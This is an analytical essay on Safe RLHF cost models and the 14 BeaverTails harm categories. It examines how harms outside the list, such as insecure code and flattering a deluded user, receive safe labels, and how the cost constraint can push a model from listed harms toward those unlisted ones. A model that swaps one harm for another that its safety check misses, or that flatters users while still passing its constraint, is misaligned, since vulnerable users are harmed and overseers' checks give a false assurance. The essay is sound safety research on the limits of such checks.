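If the secure page has a cost of $-4$, the leak settles at $-2$. The unlisted harm's cost is below zero whenever the benign answer's cost is. Adding more comparisons with benign answers doesn't help, because each new pair brings another copy of the safe label, and any comparison with a listed harm pushes the cost further down. The cost model can therefore learn from the rankings that the leak is worse than a clean answer, but not that it is unsafe. The ranking is still somewhat useful, because the language model's training penalises the cost itself and $-2$ is a worse score than $-4$.

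How often annotators use this freedom depends on the harm. Few of them would spot the flaw in the login page. They can hardly use it for false statements, because the ranking instructions largely exclude honesty. It probably works best for harms that an attentive reader can see, such as an answer that encourages a lonely user to rely on the model. Under the guide, answers that give more advice and guidance are preferred, so an annotator might well give first place to an answer that suggests calling a friend.

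The channel may also matter more in later rounds, when far fewer pairs contained two unsafe answers and presumably more contained two safe ones.

Ji and colleagues also let annotators in the second stage flag a label that seems inaccurate, in what they call rare cases. The annotator then ranks the answers according to the label they think is right, and the research team re-examines every comparison that involves the flagged answer. Changing the leak's label to unsafe would correct both mistakes. But under the rules the leak's safe label is accurate, since no category applies. The team would have to stretch a category or make an exception, and the 6 January example suggests that it was willing to leave an unlisted harm uncorrected. A flag is more useful when an annotator in the first stage has overlooked a listed harm.

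Checking labels against a second set of rules could find more of these cases. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether an answer breaks a written policy and another model gives the verdict. The system found answers that people had labelled safe but that broke the policy, including one that explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The examples are hand-picked from JailJudge, a different dataset, and Suleymanov and colleagues treat them as labelling errors, not as gaps in a list. The diabetes answer would probably be unsafe under the BeaverTails guide, because it concerns personal safety. This kind of check can only find harms that the second policy covers, so it would miss the leaky login page unless that policy covered insecure code.

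### Would the categories themselves make a better cost signal?

Ji and colleagues' experiment with 14 category classifiers as the cost signal offers evidence on whether the trouble comes from combining 14 judgments into one label. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model.

| Cost signal | Preferred on helpfulness | Preferred on harmlessness |
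|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| No cost model, single overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Both classifier versions did worse than the full method on both measures, and on harmlessness they did worse even than ordinary RLHF with a single preference. Averaging the category probabilities is a poor choice because it can score several uncertain harms above one near-certain harm. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.90 in one category and 0.02 in the other 13 has an average of 0.08, while an answer with 0.50 in three categories and 0.02 in the other 11 has an average of 0.12.

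Both versions have a worse problem with unlisted harms. If no category fits the leaky login page, all 14 probabilities should be close to zero, and so should their average and maximum. The page then gets about the lowest cost the classifiers can give. Comparing the page with a benign answer can't raise that cost, because the classifiers don't learn from rankings.

The classifier versions differ from the full method in more than one way, which makes the gap harder to interpret. A probability cannot be negative, so a constraint that keeps the average cost at or below zero would need a different limit, and Ji and colleagues don't say which one they used. Dai and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using the raw score of a single safety classifier as the cost. That score can be negative, yet the resulting model still improved much less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model. Together, the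 experiments are good evidence that the rankings contain information missing from the labels.

The published cost loss for PKU-SafeRLHF contains only the label terms, so the leak at $+1$ would get a push of $-0.73$ however the annotators ranked it. The omission of a ranking term may be a misprint, since Ji, Hong and colleagues write elsewhere that they trained the cost model with a pairwise ranking loss.

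Ji and colleagues say that the 14 categories serve to guide annotators towards the safety label. The rankings seem to matter a great deal, but the list shapes them too, because they have to agree with the labels whenever a safe answer is compared with an unsafe one. The ablation gives little direct evidence about unlisted harm. The instructions that Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4 name the same 14 categories, so GPT-4 would probably reward improvements on listed harms.

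### How much does disagreement between annotators matter?

Annotators do not apply the rules perfectly, contrary to the assumption made so far. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, two annotators agreed on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91% of the time and on the helpfulness ranking 62.39% of the time, well below the rate for the safety label. Random choices would agree half the time, so agreement on the rankings is only modestly better than chance.

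If annotators make mistakes independently, and equally often in both directions, 81.68% agreement on the safety label means that each annotator follows the rules about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives about 73% for the harmlessness ranking.

Label noise helps the cost model a little with unlisted harms. If one annotator in ten marks the leak as unsafe, the average push from the label term at a cost of $+1$ shrinks from $-0.73$ to $-0.63$. The label term alone would then settle the cost at about $-2.2$, where $\sigma(C) = 0.1$, instead of pushing it down without end. It would settle the cost at zero only if half of the annotators marked the leak as unsafe.

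One in ten may be too low for some harms, because annotators who sense that something is wrong probably look for the closest category, and they can use the catch-all for non-violent unethical behaviour. It is likely too high for the login page, where most annotators would see nothing wrong.

Ranking noise works in the opposite direction, because it weakens the only signal annotators can use to mark an unlisted harm as worse than a benign answer. In the earlier example, the leak settled at $-2$ with the secure page at $-4$. If annotators rank the two correctly only 73% of the time, the leak settles at about $-3.2$, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.8. The true gap may be even smaller, because annotators probably agree less often on pairs with the same label than the average of 60.91%. The forced order should raise that average by making them agree more often when one answer is safe and the other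 unsafe.

Each question-answer pair in the project's larger dataset received 3.34 annotations on average, which can reduce random errors. Extra annotations don't correct an error that comes from the rules, because every annotator who follows the guide will label the leak safe.

Closer supervision doesn't stop annotators from labelling unlisted harms safe. Over two months, Ji and colleagues' agreement with the annotators' work rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. For PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 suggested labels to the annotators and did the first quality check, and it agreed with the crowdworkers 82.3% of the time. Project managers and researchers, who knew the rules best, agreed with each other 88.2% of the time. These measures made the data more consistent, but an annotator who follows the rules more exactly is also more likely to label an unlisted harm safe.

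## Can a cost model recognise kinds of harm it was never told about?

A cost model can probably recognise an unlisted harm that resembles something on the list, such as a crime the categories don't name. It is much less likely to recognise one that looks like ordinary help, such as the leaky login page. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a Safe RLHF cost model. The evidence comes from studies of how language models represent harm, experiments on related classifiers, and the accuracy figures Dai and colleagues reported for their own cost models.

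### Mislabelled harm and unseen harm

The answer depends largely on whether the harm appears in the training data. If the data include the leaky login page, labelled safe, the network is taught that such pages are safe, and the better it learns this, the lower the cost it will give the next one. If the data contain no such page, the loss has no term for it, and the page's cost depends on how the network generalises from other answers.

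The harms missing from the cost model's training data depend largely on the prompts. Most prompts came from existing sets of hostile questions, in which harms to well-meaning users are probably rare. The missing harms also depend on the model that answered the prompts, and Alpaca-7B probably could not have manipulated anyone with much skill. Dai and colleagues also capped each training example at 512 tokens, so a harm that appears only late in a long answer would be missing.

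More than a quarter of the prompts in each round had nothing to do with safety, which makes the two cases harder to separate. Annotators presumably labelled nearly all the answers to these prompts safe, whether or not the answers were any good. Even if none of those answers was a login page that leaks data, such a page resembles harmless code far more than it resembles a threat or a bomb recipe. The cost model can therefore give a low cost to an unseen harm that looks like ordinary help.

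### From fourteen categories to harm in general

A cost model might recognise unlisted harms because it starts from a pretrained language model. Dai and colleagues initialised every layer except the last with the pretrained weights of LLaMA-7B, and the new final layer with random values. Pretraining had already exposed the network to a great deal of text about crime, cruelty and deceit, including kinds that the 14 categories leave out, so the safety labels perhaps only had to teach it to give such things a high cost.

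A simplified picture of the final layer shows when that would be enough. The layer multiplies the network's internal activations by learned weights $w$ and adds up the results. Suppose that the activations for a harmful answer differ from those for a harmless one by a part $u$ that all harms share and a part $r_k$ that belongs to category $k$. If a harmless answer costs $C_0$, the harmful one costs

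$$C_k = C_0 + w \cdot u + w \cdot r_k.$$

When a category is missing from the data, the weights have not been trained to respond to $r_k$, so the last term is probably close to zero. Suppose a harmless answer costs $-3$ and a listed harm costs $+1$, so that the shared part and the last term add up to 4 for the listed harm. If the shared part is 2, an unseen harm costs $-1$, which is higher than the cost of a harmless answer but still below zero, so the cost model classes it as safe. In this example, the shared part must exceed 3 for the model to class an unseen harm as unsafe.

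Having many categories helps the cost model recognise unseen harms. Early in training, every unsafe answer pushes the weights towards $u$, but if the categories are equally common, only one in fourteen pushes them towards any particular $r_k$. If $u$ and $r_k$ are equally long and at right angles to each other, the shared part contributes 14 times as much as the specific part, or about 3.7 of the 4 points, and the unseen harm gets a cost of $+0.7$. If $r_k$ is three times as long as $u$, the specific part's contribution grows ninefold, the shared part supplies only about 2.4 points, and the unseen harm gets a cost of $-0.6$.

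A real cost model is more complicated than this picture, because training also changes the earlier layers and some of the 14 categories are much more common than others. Even so, the things to look for in the evidence are how large the shared part is and whether an unlisted harm has it at all.

### Do language models represent harm as one thing or many?

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found considerable overlap between the weights that models use to produce different categories of harm. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies of several models, scored each weight by how much it helped to produce them, and set the highest-scoring weights to zero, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful output and left most general skills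 intact.

To see whether different harms depend on the same weights, the team chose weights using one category and tested the model on another, after removing prompts that belonged to both. Weights chosen using malware examples also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Almost every pair of categories showed the same effect.

This is good evidence about how models produce harm, but a cost model has to recognise it. Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities can be separated, since their pruned models could still identify harmful requests and explain the risks. The clean separation between harmful and harmless abilities also appeared mainly in models that had gone through safety training, which LLaMA-7B had not. The categories they tested, which also included privacy violations, are all familiar kinds of misconduct, and none resembles insecure code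 or emotional dependence.

The findings on recognition are more mixed. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to harmfulness differs between risk categories in every model tested. These directions lie further apart in newer models such as Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in older ones, which in the simplified picture above means a larger specific part. A cost model built on a better language model might therefore represent more kinds of harm without extending its labels to them any more readily.

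*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separates the harm component that categories share from the part specific to each category, across 11 risk categories and three models. The experiments remove the shared component from each category's direction, then add the remainder to a model's activations to test its effect. The remainder still conveys harmfulness in some categories but not in others, and the pattern is similar in all three models. A cost model that had learned only the shared component would presumably lose more in the categories where the remainder conveys harmfulness, and little in the rest.

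The same experiments also give some support for generalisation. Adding a category's remainder at one layer increased the shared harm signal in later layers. A cost model computes its score from the last layer, so by then some category-specific information may already have become part of the shared signal, even for a category with no training examples. However, the three models were instruction-tuned, and a plain pretrained model may do this less.

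In the workshop paper *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) learned harm directions from one dataset and tested them, without retraining, on seven others. The results give a rough sense of how well such directions work on new data. They are reported as F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flagged items that were unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 100. On HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the method scored between 97 and 99 for the four models they used. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, it scored between 63 and 75.

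### What models call harmful without a list

Another way to find out what a language model already recognises as harmful is to have it classify requests without giving it any categories. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) did this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with six general models, since overtaken by newer ones, using a short instruction to classify each request as harmful or benign. They compared these models with specialised detection systems, including Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4. The table gives the share of direct harmful requests that four of the systems caught in five of the study's 11 harm categories.

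| System | Mass-casualty weapons | Malware and hacking | Disinformation | Government decisions | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% | 70% | 73% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 70% | 67% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 90% | 70% | 67% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 80% | 47% | 57% | 47% |

The general models caught almost all flagrant harms and outperformed the specialised systems overall. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more for this task than specialised training, which is a good sign for cost models that start from a pretrained network.

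Expert advice is the exception, and it is the category closest to the hard cases from the lists. Every general model caught 30% or less of these requests, and DeepSeek V3 caught one in thirty. Llama Guard 4 and one commercial product, Lakera, did better than all of them. A request for medical or financial advice contains nothing wicked, and the danger depends on rules about who should give such advice and on whether the reply is correct. Pretraining seems to be a poor guide to such harms, although each category had only about 30 harmful requests, and the systems judged the requests alone, whereas a cost model also gets the answer as input.

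A model may also recognise a harm without giving it a bad score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model before and after training on 160,800 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. The earlier version had been trained on comparisons about summaries, web answers and following instructions. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, and the study estimated how much each feature added to the score. Other things being equal, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before the training on Anthropic's data and 2.09 points higher afterwards.

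In this model, the penalty for harm came from the safety data. The experiment doesn't show how far the penalty extended beyond the harms in those data.

Revel and colleagues also found that, even after training, the reward model preferred the answer that people had rejected in 26% of pairs. On the pairs that it got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on the pairs that it got right both times. Two separately trained models thus tended to disagree with the same human labels. Some of those labels were probably mistakes, and the reward model had in effect overridden them by following the pattern in the rest of the data.

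A cost model might do the same with an occasional unlisted harm if it resembles a listed one. Suppose an annotator reads an answer about secretly poisoning a neighbour's hedge and labels it safe because no category seems to mention plants. The data also contain thousands of unsafe labels on similar acts of malice, so the network may well score the answer above zero. This is much less likely for insecure code, because annotators who follow the guide label every example safe and nothing similar in the rest of the data is labelled unsafe.

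### Experiments that leave a category out

A direct test would be to train a cost model on BeaverTails without any examples of one category, such as animal abuse, and count how many harmful answers of that kind still score above zero. A second run could keep those examples but label them safe, to measure how much worse a wrong label is than no label. Both runs look feasible because the dataset records the categories for each answer.

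Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the BeaverTails categories to study a related question in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones in one category, non-violent unethical behaviour. They then measured whether four standard methods could tell from the classifier's outputs and activations that an answer came from another category. They set the methods to accept 95% of the familiar examples.

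At that setting, the four methods also accepted as familiar 90% to 98% of the examples about sexual content, drugs and weapons, and 92% to 95% of those about discrimination and hate speech. Unfamiliar text unrelated to harm was easier to spot, and the best method wrongly accepted only 24% of a set of school maths problems. Abbas and colleagues trained a detector on artificial examples of unfamiliar text, which cut the figures to 56% for the first group of harm categories and 66% for the second. Even a detector trained on real examples of the other categories wrongly accepted 22% and 51%, respectively.

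The classifier responds so similarly to hate speech and to unethical behaviour that it may treat them as the same sort of thing and mark both unsafe. But this similarity also means that its uncertainty gives little warning when a harm comes from outside its training categories, so a developer could not rely on it to find the gaps in a list. The published scores compare familiar with unfamiliar harms but do not show how many of the unfamiliar ones the classifier called unacceptable, so they do not settle whether it recognises them as harmful.

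Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, tested whether models can detect that a harm is missing from a list. They took seven test sets, each with its own category list, and removed half the categories from each list. Given an unsafe item and the shortened list, a model had to decide whether the item fitted any remaining category and, if not, suggest a name for the missing one. The training of ProGuard, their own guard model, included shortened lists. The table shows the range of both scores across the seven sets, each with a maximum of 100.

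| Model | Noticing that no category fits (F1) | Naming the missing category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–43 | 4–36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32–57 | 0–9 |
| ProGuard, 3 billion parameters | 39–55 | 5–33 |
| ProGuard, 7 billion parameters | 57–68 | 6–33 |

When an item's category had been removed, the commercial models tended to assign it to one of the remaining categories. Training on the task helped, but the best scores are not high. A model that always answered "no category fits" would have an F1 of 67 on a test set in which half the items had lost their category.

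These results are limited evidence about cost models, because every item in the test was unsafe and the model's task was to sort the items into categories. A cost model only has to score harmful answers above zero, and for that purpose assigning a harm to the wrong category does not matter. The experiment is more relevant to whether a model can identify missing categories by itself.

### Judging by another group's standards

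Researchers have more often tested safety classifiers on whole datasets not used in their training. These tests change the wording, labelling standards and mix of harms at once, so a low score can't be attributed to missing categories alone.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained small classifiers on one set of labelled prompts and tested them on others. Their largest version, with 304 million parameters, was trained on the Aegis 2.0 dataset and scored 87.5 out of 100 on that dataset's test prompts. It scored 79.0 on WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, and 70.0 on the real conversations in ToxicChat. The classifier is far smaller than LLaMA-7B, and a larger network's score might drop less on other datasets.

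*Geometry-Lite* (2026) reports one of the more careful tests of this kind. It uses probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. It trains them on six of seven safety benchmarks and tests them on the one left out, repeating this for nine language models. When BeaverTails was left out, a probe scored a random unsafe item above a random safe one 73% to 77% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing. The best methods reached 89% when results from all seven held-out benchmarks were pooled, so BeaverTails seems harder than most for probes trained on other benchmarks. This is weak evidence about unseen categories, because BeaverTails's labels are noisy and the other six benchmarks probably cover many of the same harms.

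In the same tests, simple probes based on the difference between the average safe and average unsafe activations did as well on unfamiliar benchmarks as probes with an optimised boundary, even though the optimised probes did better on familiar data. Training a cost model also optimises a boundary, so its accuracy on familiar data may likewise overstate its accuracy on unfamiliar data.

The accuracy of guard models built on other category lists depends heavily on the standard they are judged by. Suleymanov and colleagues tested several of them on samples of 180 items each from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama Guard 4 correctly classified 84% of the PKU-SafeRLHF sample but only 50% of the BeaverTails sample. Its accuracy and F1 together suggest that the BeaverTails sample was almost entirely unsafe, in which case the model missed about half of the harmful items.

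These systems probably already had enough knowledge. In the same experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged 19% of the BeaverTails sample correctly with a basic instruction, and 72% when the instruction asked it to reason about the case first. The model's knowledge was the same both times, but its standard for what counted as unsafe apparently changed. A cost model learns that standard from its safety labels, which come from the list.

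The exact scores are not very reliable. ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model from Google, had an F1 of 23 on BeaverTails in tests by Suleymanov and colleagues and 57 in tests by Yu and colleagues. WildGuard, another guard model, scored 88 in the first set of tests and 73 in the second. The scores depend on the sample and the exact question as much as on the model.

### Why label accuracy fell after the first round

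The only accuracy figures for Safe RLHF's own cost models come from the three training rounds. The last column is for a single cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label predicted correctly | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Ranking predicted correctly | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
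| Share of prompts from red-teaming | 0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | |

The error rate on the safety label rose from 4.4% to 15.5% in the round when researchers first added their own red-team prompts. Those prompts used new tactics to draw out harms already on the list. If a cost model makes more errors when listed harms are drawn out in new ways, it would presumably make even more on kinds of harm that are not on the list. This gives some support to reading the fall in accuracy as a sign of weak generalisation.

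The figures are far from proof that a cost model can recognise kinds of harm it was never told about, mainly because they don't measure transfer. They appear to show how each round's cost model performed on held-out data from its own round, so the second model had red-team examples to learn from. Testing transfer would mean evaluating the first cost model on the second round's answers, and Dai and colleagues do not report that comparison.

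The red-team prompts were also too few to account for the fall in accuracy. If they made up the same share of the test answers as of the prompts, and accuracy on everything else had stayed at 95.62%, the second cost model would have scored about 86.6% overall even if it had got every red-team answer wrong. It scored 84.54%, so its accuracy must have dropped on other prompts as well, unless the red-team prompts received far more answers than the rest.

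The most likely cause is that the answers changed. Training had removed most of the obviously harmful ones, and the harmful answers that Beaver-v1 still gave would tend to be those the first cost model had missed. Borderline answers are also harder for people to label, so some of the "errors" in later rounds may be cases where the annotator was wrong or two annotators would have disagreed. After the first round, the team also added the small penalty that pulls costs towards zero, though a penalty of that size is unlikely to have moved many answers across the line between harmless and harmful.

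These accuracy figures can't show whether a cost model recognises unlisted harms, because they measure agreement with labels that annotators assigned using the 14 categories. A cost model that gave the leaky login page a cost of $-4$ would be marked correct. The prompts that Dai and colleagues used to evaluate the finished language models provide little more evidence about unlisted harms. They wrote some of these prompts to match the 14 categories and took the rest from public datasets and from a tenth of each round's red-team prompts.

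## When does the constraint steer a model toward unlisted harm?

The safety constraint can make an unlisted harm more common if that harm earns nearly as much reward as a listed one and the cost model gives it a low score. The model can then meet the cost limit by swapping the listed harm for the unlisted one, with little loss of reward. The result is displacement, a rise in unlisted harm caused by the same training that reduces listed harm. A small example with made-up numbers shows how this happens.

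### Three answers to one prompt

A man who believes that his colleagues read his thoughts through the office lights might ask a model how to make them stop. The model can refuse to answer, explain how to frighten the colleagues, or praise him for noticing and agree with him. Explaining how to frighten them is a listed harm under violence, but praising and agreeing with him probably fits none of the 14 categories.

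| Answer | Reward | Cost | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Threats (listed harm) | 3 | +4 | 5 |
| Flattery (unlisted harm) | 2.5 | −3 | 5 |

True harm is how bad the answer really is, and nothing in training measures it. The limit on average cost is −3, as in the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF.

Suppose first that the model can only refuse or suggest threats. If it suggests threats in a share $p$ of its answers, the average cost is $-4 + 8p$, which stays within the limit as long as $p$ is at most 1/8. Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy suggests threats 1/8 of the time. Its average reward is 0.375 and its average true harm is 0.625. Without the constraint, the model would always suggest threats and the average true harm would be 5, so the constraint works well in this case.

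If the model can also use flattery, which has a cost of exactly −3, it can flatter the man every time and still meet the limit. The average reward rises to 2.5 and the true harm to 5, eight times as much as before. No mixture that meets the limit earns a higher average reward, because flattery adds 2.5 points of reward over refusing for 1 point of cost, while threats add 3 points of reward for 8 points of cost.

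Training with the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ leads to the same answer. It favours the answer with the highest $R - \lambda C$, which is $4\lambda$ for the refusal, $3 - 4\lambda$ for the threats and $2.5 + 3\lambda$ for the flattery. Flattery beats threats when $\lambda$ is above 1/14, about 0.07, and beats refusal when $\lambda$ is below 2.5. In all three rounds, $\lambda$ started within this range, at 0.5 or 1.

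The multiplier's updates also move $\lambda$ into the range between 0.07 and 2.5 if it starts outside. When $\lambda$ is below 0.07, the model suggests threats, the average cost is +4, and $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 2.5, the model always refuses, the average cost is one point below the limit, and $\lambda$ falls. Once the model always flatters, the average cost equals the limit and $\lambda$ stops changing.

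Compared with training on reward alone, the constraint lowers the average cost from +4 to −3 and removes the listed harm, but the true harm is still 5.

The same thing would happen under the stricter limit that Dai and colleagues started from, which applies to every answer rather than to the average cost. The flattery still passes that limit and the threats fail it, so the best policy would flatter the man every time.

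The example leaves out the answer a good model would give, which is a kind reply that doesn't endorse the belief and suggests talking to a doctor. Suppose this reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of −4. It beats flattery whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5, so a model that starts training at $\lambda = 1$ learns to give it. The average cost is then −4, so the multiplier falls, and at the third round's step size it drops below 0.5 after about 25 updates. The model then switches to flattery. It keeps giving the kind reply only if the reward model scores that reply at least as high as the flattery.

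### Paying for listed harm with unlisted harm

The constraint can also steer a model toward unlisted harm because it limits the average cost. Three flattering answers at −3 each and two sets of threats at +4 each total −1, so together they meet the first round's limit of 0, although all five answers do harm. Refusals can offset threats too, but each refusal gives up all 3 points of reward that threats would earn, whereas flattery gives up only half a point.

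Flattery on one topic can also offset listed harm on another. Suppose half of the prompts resemble the man's, and the other half allow only a refusal or a listed harm, with the same scores as before. Without flattery, a limit of 0 lets the model give listed harms in half of its answers, which might mean half on each topic. With flattery, the best policy flatters on every prompt of the first kind and gives the listed harm on 7/8 of the prompts of the second kind. Listed harm falls from 50% to 44% of answers overall, but rises from half to 7/8 on the second topic.

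The constraint steers a model toward an unlisted harm only when that harm replaces something with a higher cost score. Replacing threats with flattery frees up 7 points of cost that the model can use elsewhere, but replacing a refusal with flattery uses up one point.

Experiments show this kind of slack in real training. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* starts from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its answers had a cost above zero. Further training under the average limit made the model no safer, but penalizing every answer with a cost above zero reduced the number of unsafe answers.

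Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) report similar evidence in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model without reinforcement learning, under an average-cost limit of 0. Their preferred version had an average cost of −0.58 with a spread of 16.70, presumably a standard deviation. If the costs roughly follow a bell curve, close to half of the answers had costs above the limit.

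Both experiments use a learned cost to count unsafe answers, so they show that the constraint has slack but can't show that unlisted harms provide it. Penalising each unsafe answer separately would block this route but not the first, because flattery never has a cost above zero.

### Conditions for displacement

Write $R_L$ and $C_L$ for the reward and cost of the listed harm, $R_U$ and $C_U$ for those of the unlisted harm, and $C_0$ for the cost of a refusal, whose reward is 0. If the refusal has the lowest cost and the listed harm the highest, the unlisted harm has the best score when

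$$\frac{R_L - R_U}{C_L - C_U} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{R_U}{C_U - C_0}.$$

The reward model must therefore score the unlisted harm as helpful, or the upper end of the range is too low to matter. If it scores the unlisted harm above the listed one, the lower end drops below zero, and training favors the unlisted harm even without the constraint. That is a fault in the reward model that would also affect ordinary RLHF. The constraint causes the shift only when the reward model scores the unlisted harm somewhat below the listed one.

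The unlisted harm must also be able to replace the listed one, which probably rules out most pairs of harms. For example, an insecure login page can't replace a bomb recipe. Flattery, false reassurance and subtle manipulation are better candidates, because they can replace many kinds of harmful advice to an upset or angry user. The slack route requires less, because the two harms only need to share an average.

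If annotators always ranked the flattery as more harmful than a benign answer, its cost would settle at about −2, like that of the leaky login page. To show how low the cost has to be for the constraint to steer the model toward flattery, the table gives the best policy at several costs, with the limit at −3 and everything else unchanged.

| Cost of flattery | Best policy | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|
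| −3 | Always flatters | 5 |
| −2 | Flatters 1/2 of the time, otherwise refuses | 2.5 |
| +1 | Flatters 1/5 of the time, otherwise refuses | 1 |
| +3 | Suggests threats 1/8 of the time, otherwise refuses | 0.625 |

Even when the cost model scores flattery at +1, correctly classing it as unsafe, the language model replaces threats with flattery, and the true harm is higher than if flattery weren't available. The language model switches back to threats when flattery's cost reaches about 2.7. A cost model that generalises well enough to recognise an unlisted harm therefore limits the damage, but it prevents this displacement only if it scores the unlisted harm nearly as high as the listed one.

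The remaining condition concerns the reference model, which must give the unlisted harm often enough for training to find it.

### What the pull towards the reference model can prevent

The penalty for straying from the reference model has a precise effect if training is idealised as a search over all possible policies. Fix a prompt and a value of $\lambda$, ignore the clipping of updates and the extra loss that Dai and colleagues use to preserve the model's instruction-following, and let $\kappa$ be the strength of the pull. The model then maximises

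$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{R(y)-\lambda C(y)}{1+\lambda} \;-\; \kappa \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so at the optimum a small increase in any answer's probability must bring the same gain $m$:

$$\frac{R(y)-\lambda C(y)}{1+\lambda} - \kappa\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \kappa = m.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)-\lambda C(y)}{\kappa(1+\lambda)}\right).$$

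In the 2023 preprint, the pull toward the reference model is half as strong as in the final version, so $\kappa = \beta/2$ and the formula becomes $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big(2(R-\lambda C)/(\beta(1+\lambda))\big)$. In the final version, $\kappa = \beta$ and the factor of 2 disappears. Liu and colleagues derive a similar optimum, but their exponent is $(R-\lambda C)/\beta$ because they don't divide the scores by $1+\lambda$.

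The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its scores. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a very rare answer needs very good scores to become common. Raising a kind of answer from a share $q$ to nearly every answer carries a penalty of $\kappa\ln(1/q)$ points. With $\kappa = 0.1$, that is about 0.46 points for an answer the reference model produces 1% of the time and 1.38 points for one it produces once in a million answers. In the three-answer example, flattery's lead over refusal is about 1.48 points once the multiplier has settled, which exceeds the penalty even for a one-in-a-million answer.

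The next table gives the share of flattery at the optimum, assuming a reference model that refuses and suggests threats equally often and rarely flatters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier settles at about 0.4 in both versions.

| Flattery in the reference model | After training, final version | After training, 2023 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 thousand | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 83% | over 99.9% |
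| 1 in 100 million | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | under 0.1% | 96% |

Real training is much less thorough, because it learns only from answers that the model produces. In the third round, the model gives two answers to each of 5,550 prompts in each of four passes, for a total of about 44,000 answers, or eight per prompt. An answer that occurs once in a million times would most likely never turn up. However, changing the reference model between rounds makes training more thorough, because a kind of answer that reaches 5% in one round is easy to find in the next.

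The penalty for moving away from the reference model protects well against strange text that exploits a flaw in the scores, because the reference model almost never writes such text. But ordinary language models often produce flattery, confident errors and insecure code, so the penalty does little to prevent them. It depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so replacing threats with flattery is penalised no more than replacing them with refusals if the reference model produces flattery and refusals equally often.

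Better optimisation doesn't solve this problem. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, prove bounds on how far their training method can exceed the limit on average cost. The bounds apply to the cost function that they assume underlies the annotators' choices. But annotators who follow the BeaverTails guide would label the flattery safe, so that function is also likely to give it a low cost. A model could therefore stay within the bounds and still flatter the man every time.

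### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a general version of the problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine is given an objective that includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing some attributes can mean reducing others. The machine keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

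"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a machine's optimization of an incomplete objective converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing every incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. The typical case is diminishing returns, where each further gain in an attribute brings less value for the resources it uses.

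One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 for each of these and nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, the true value rises at first and then falls.

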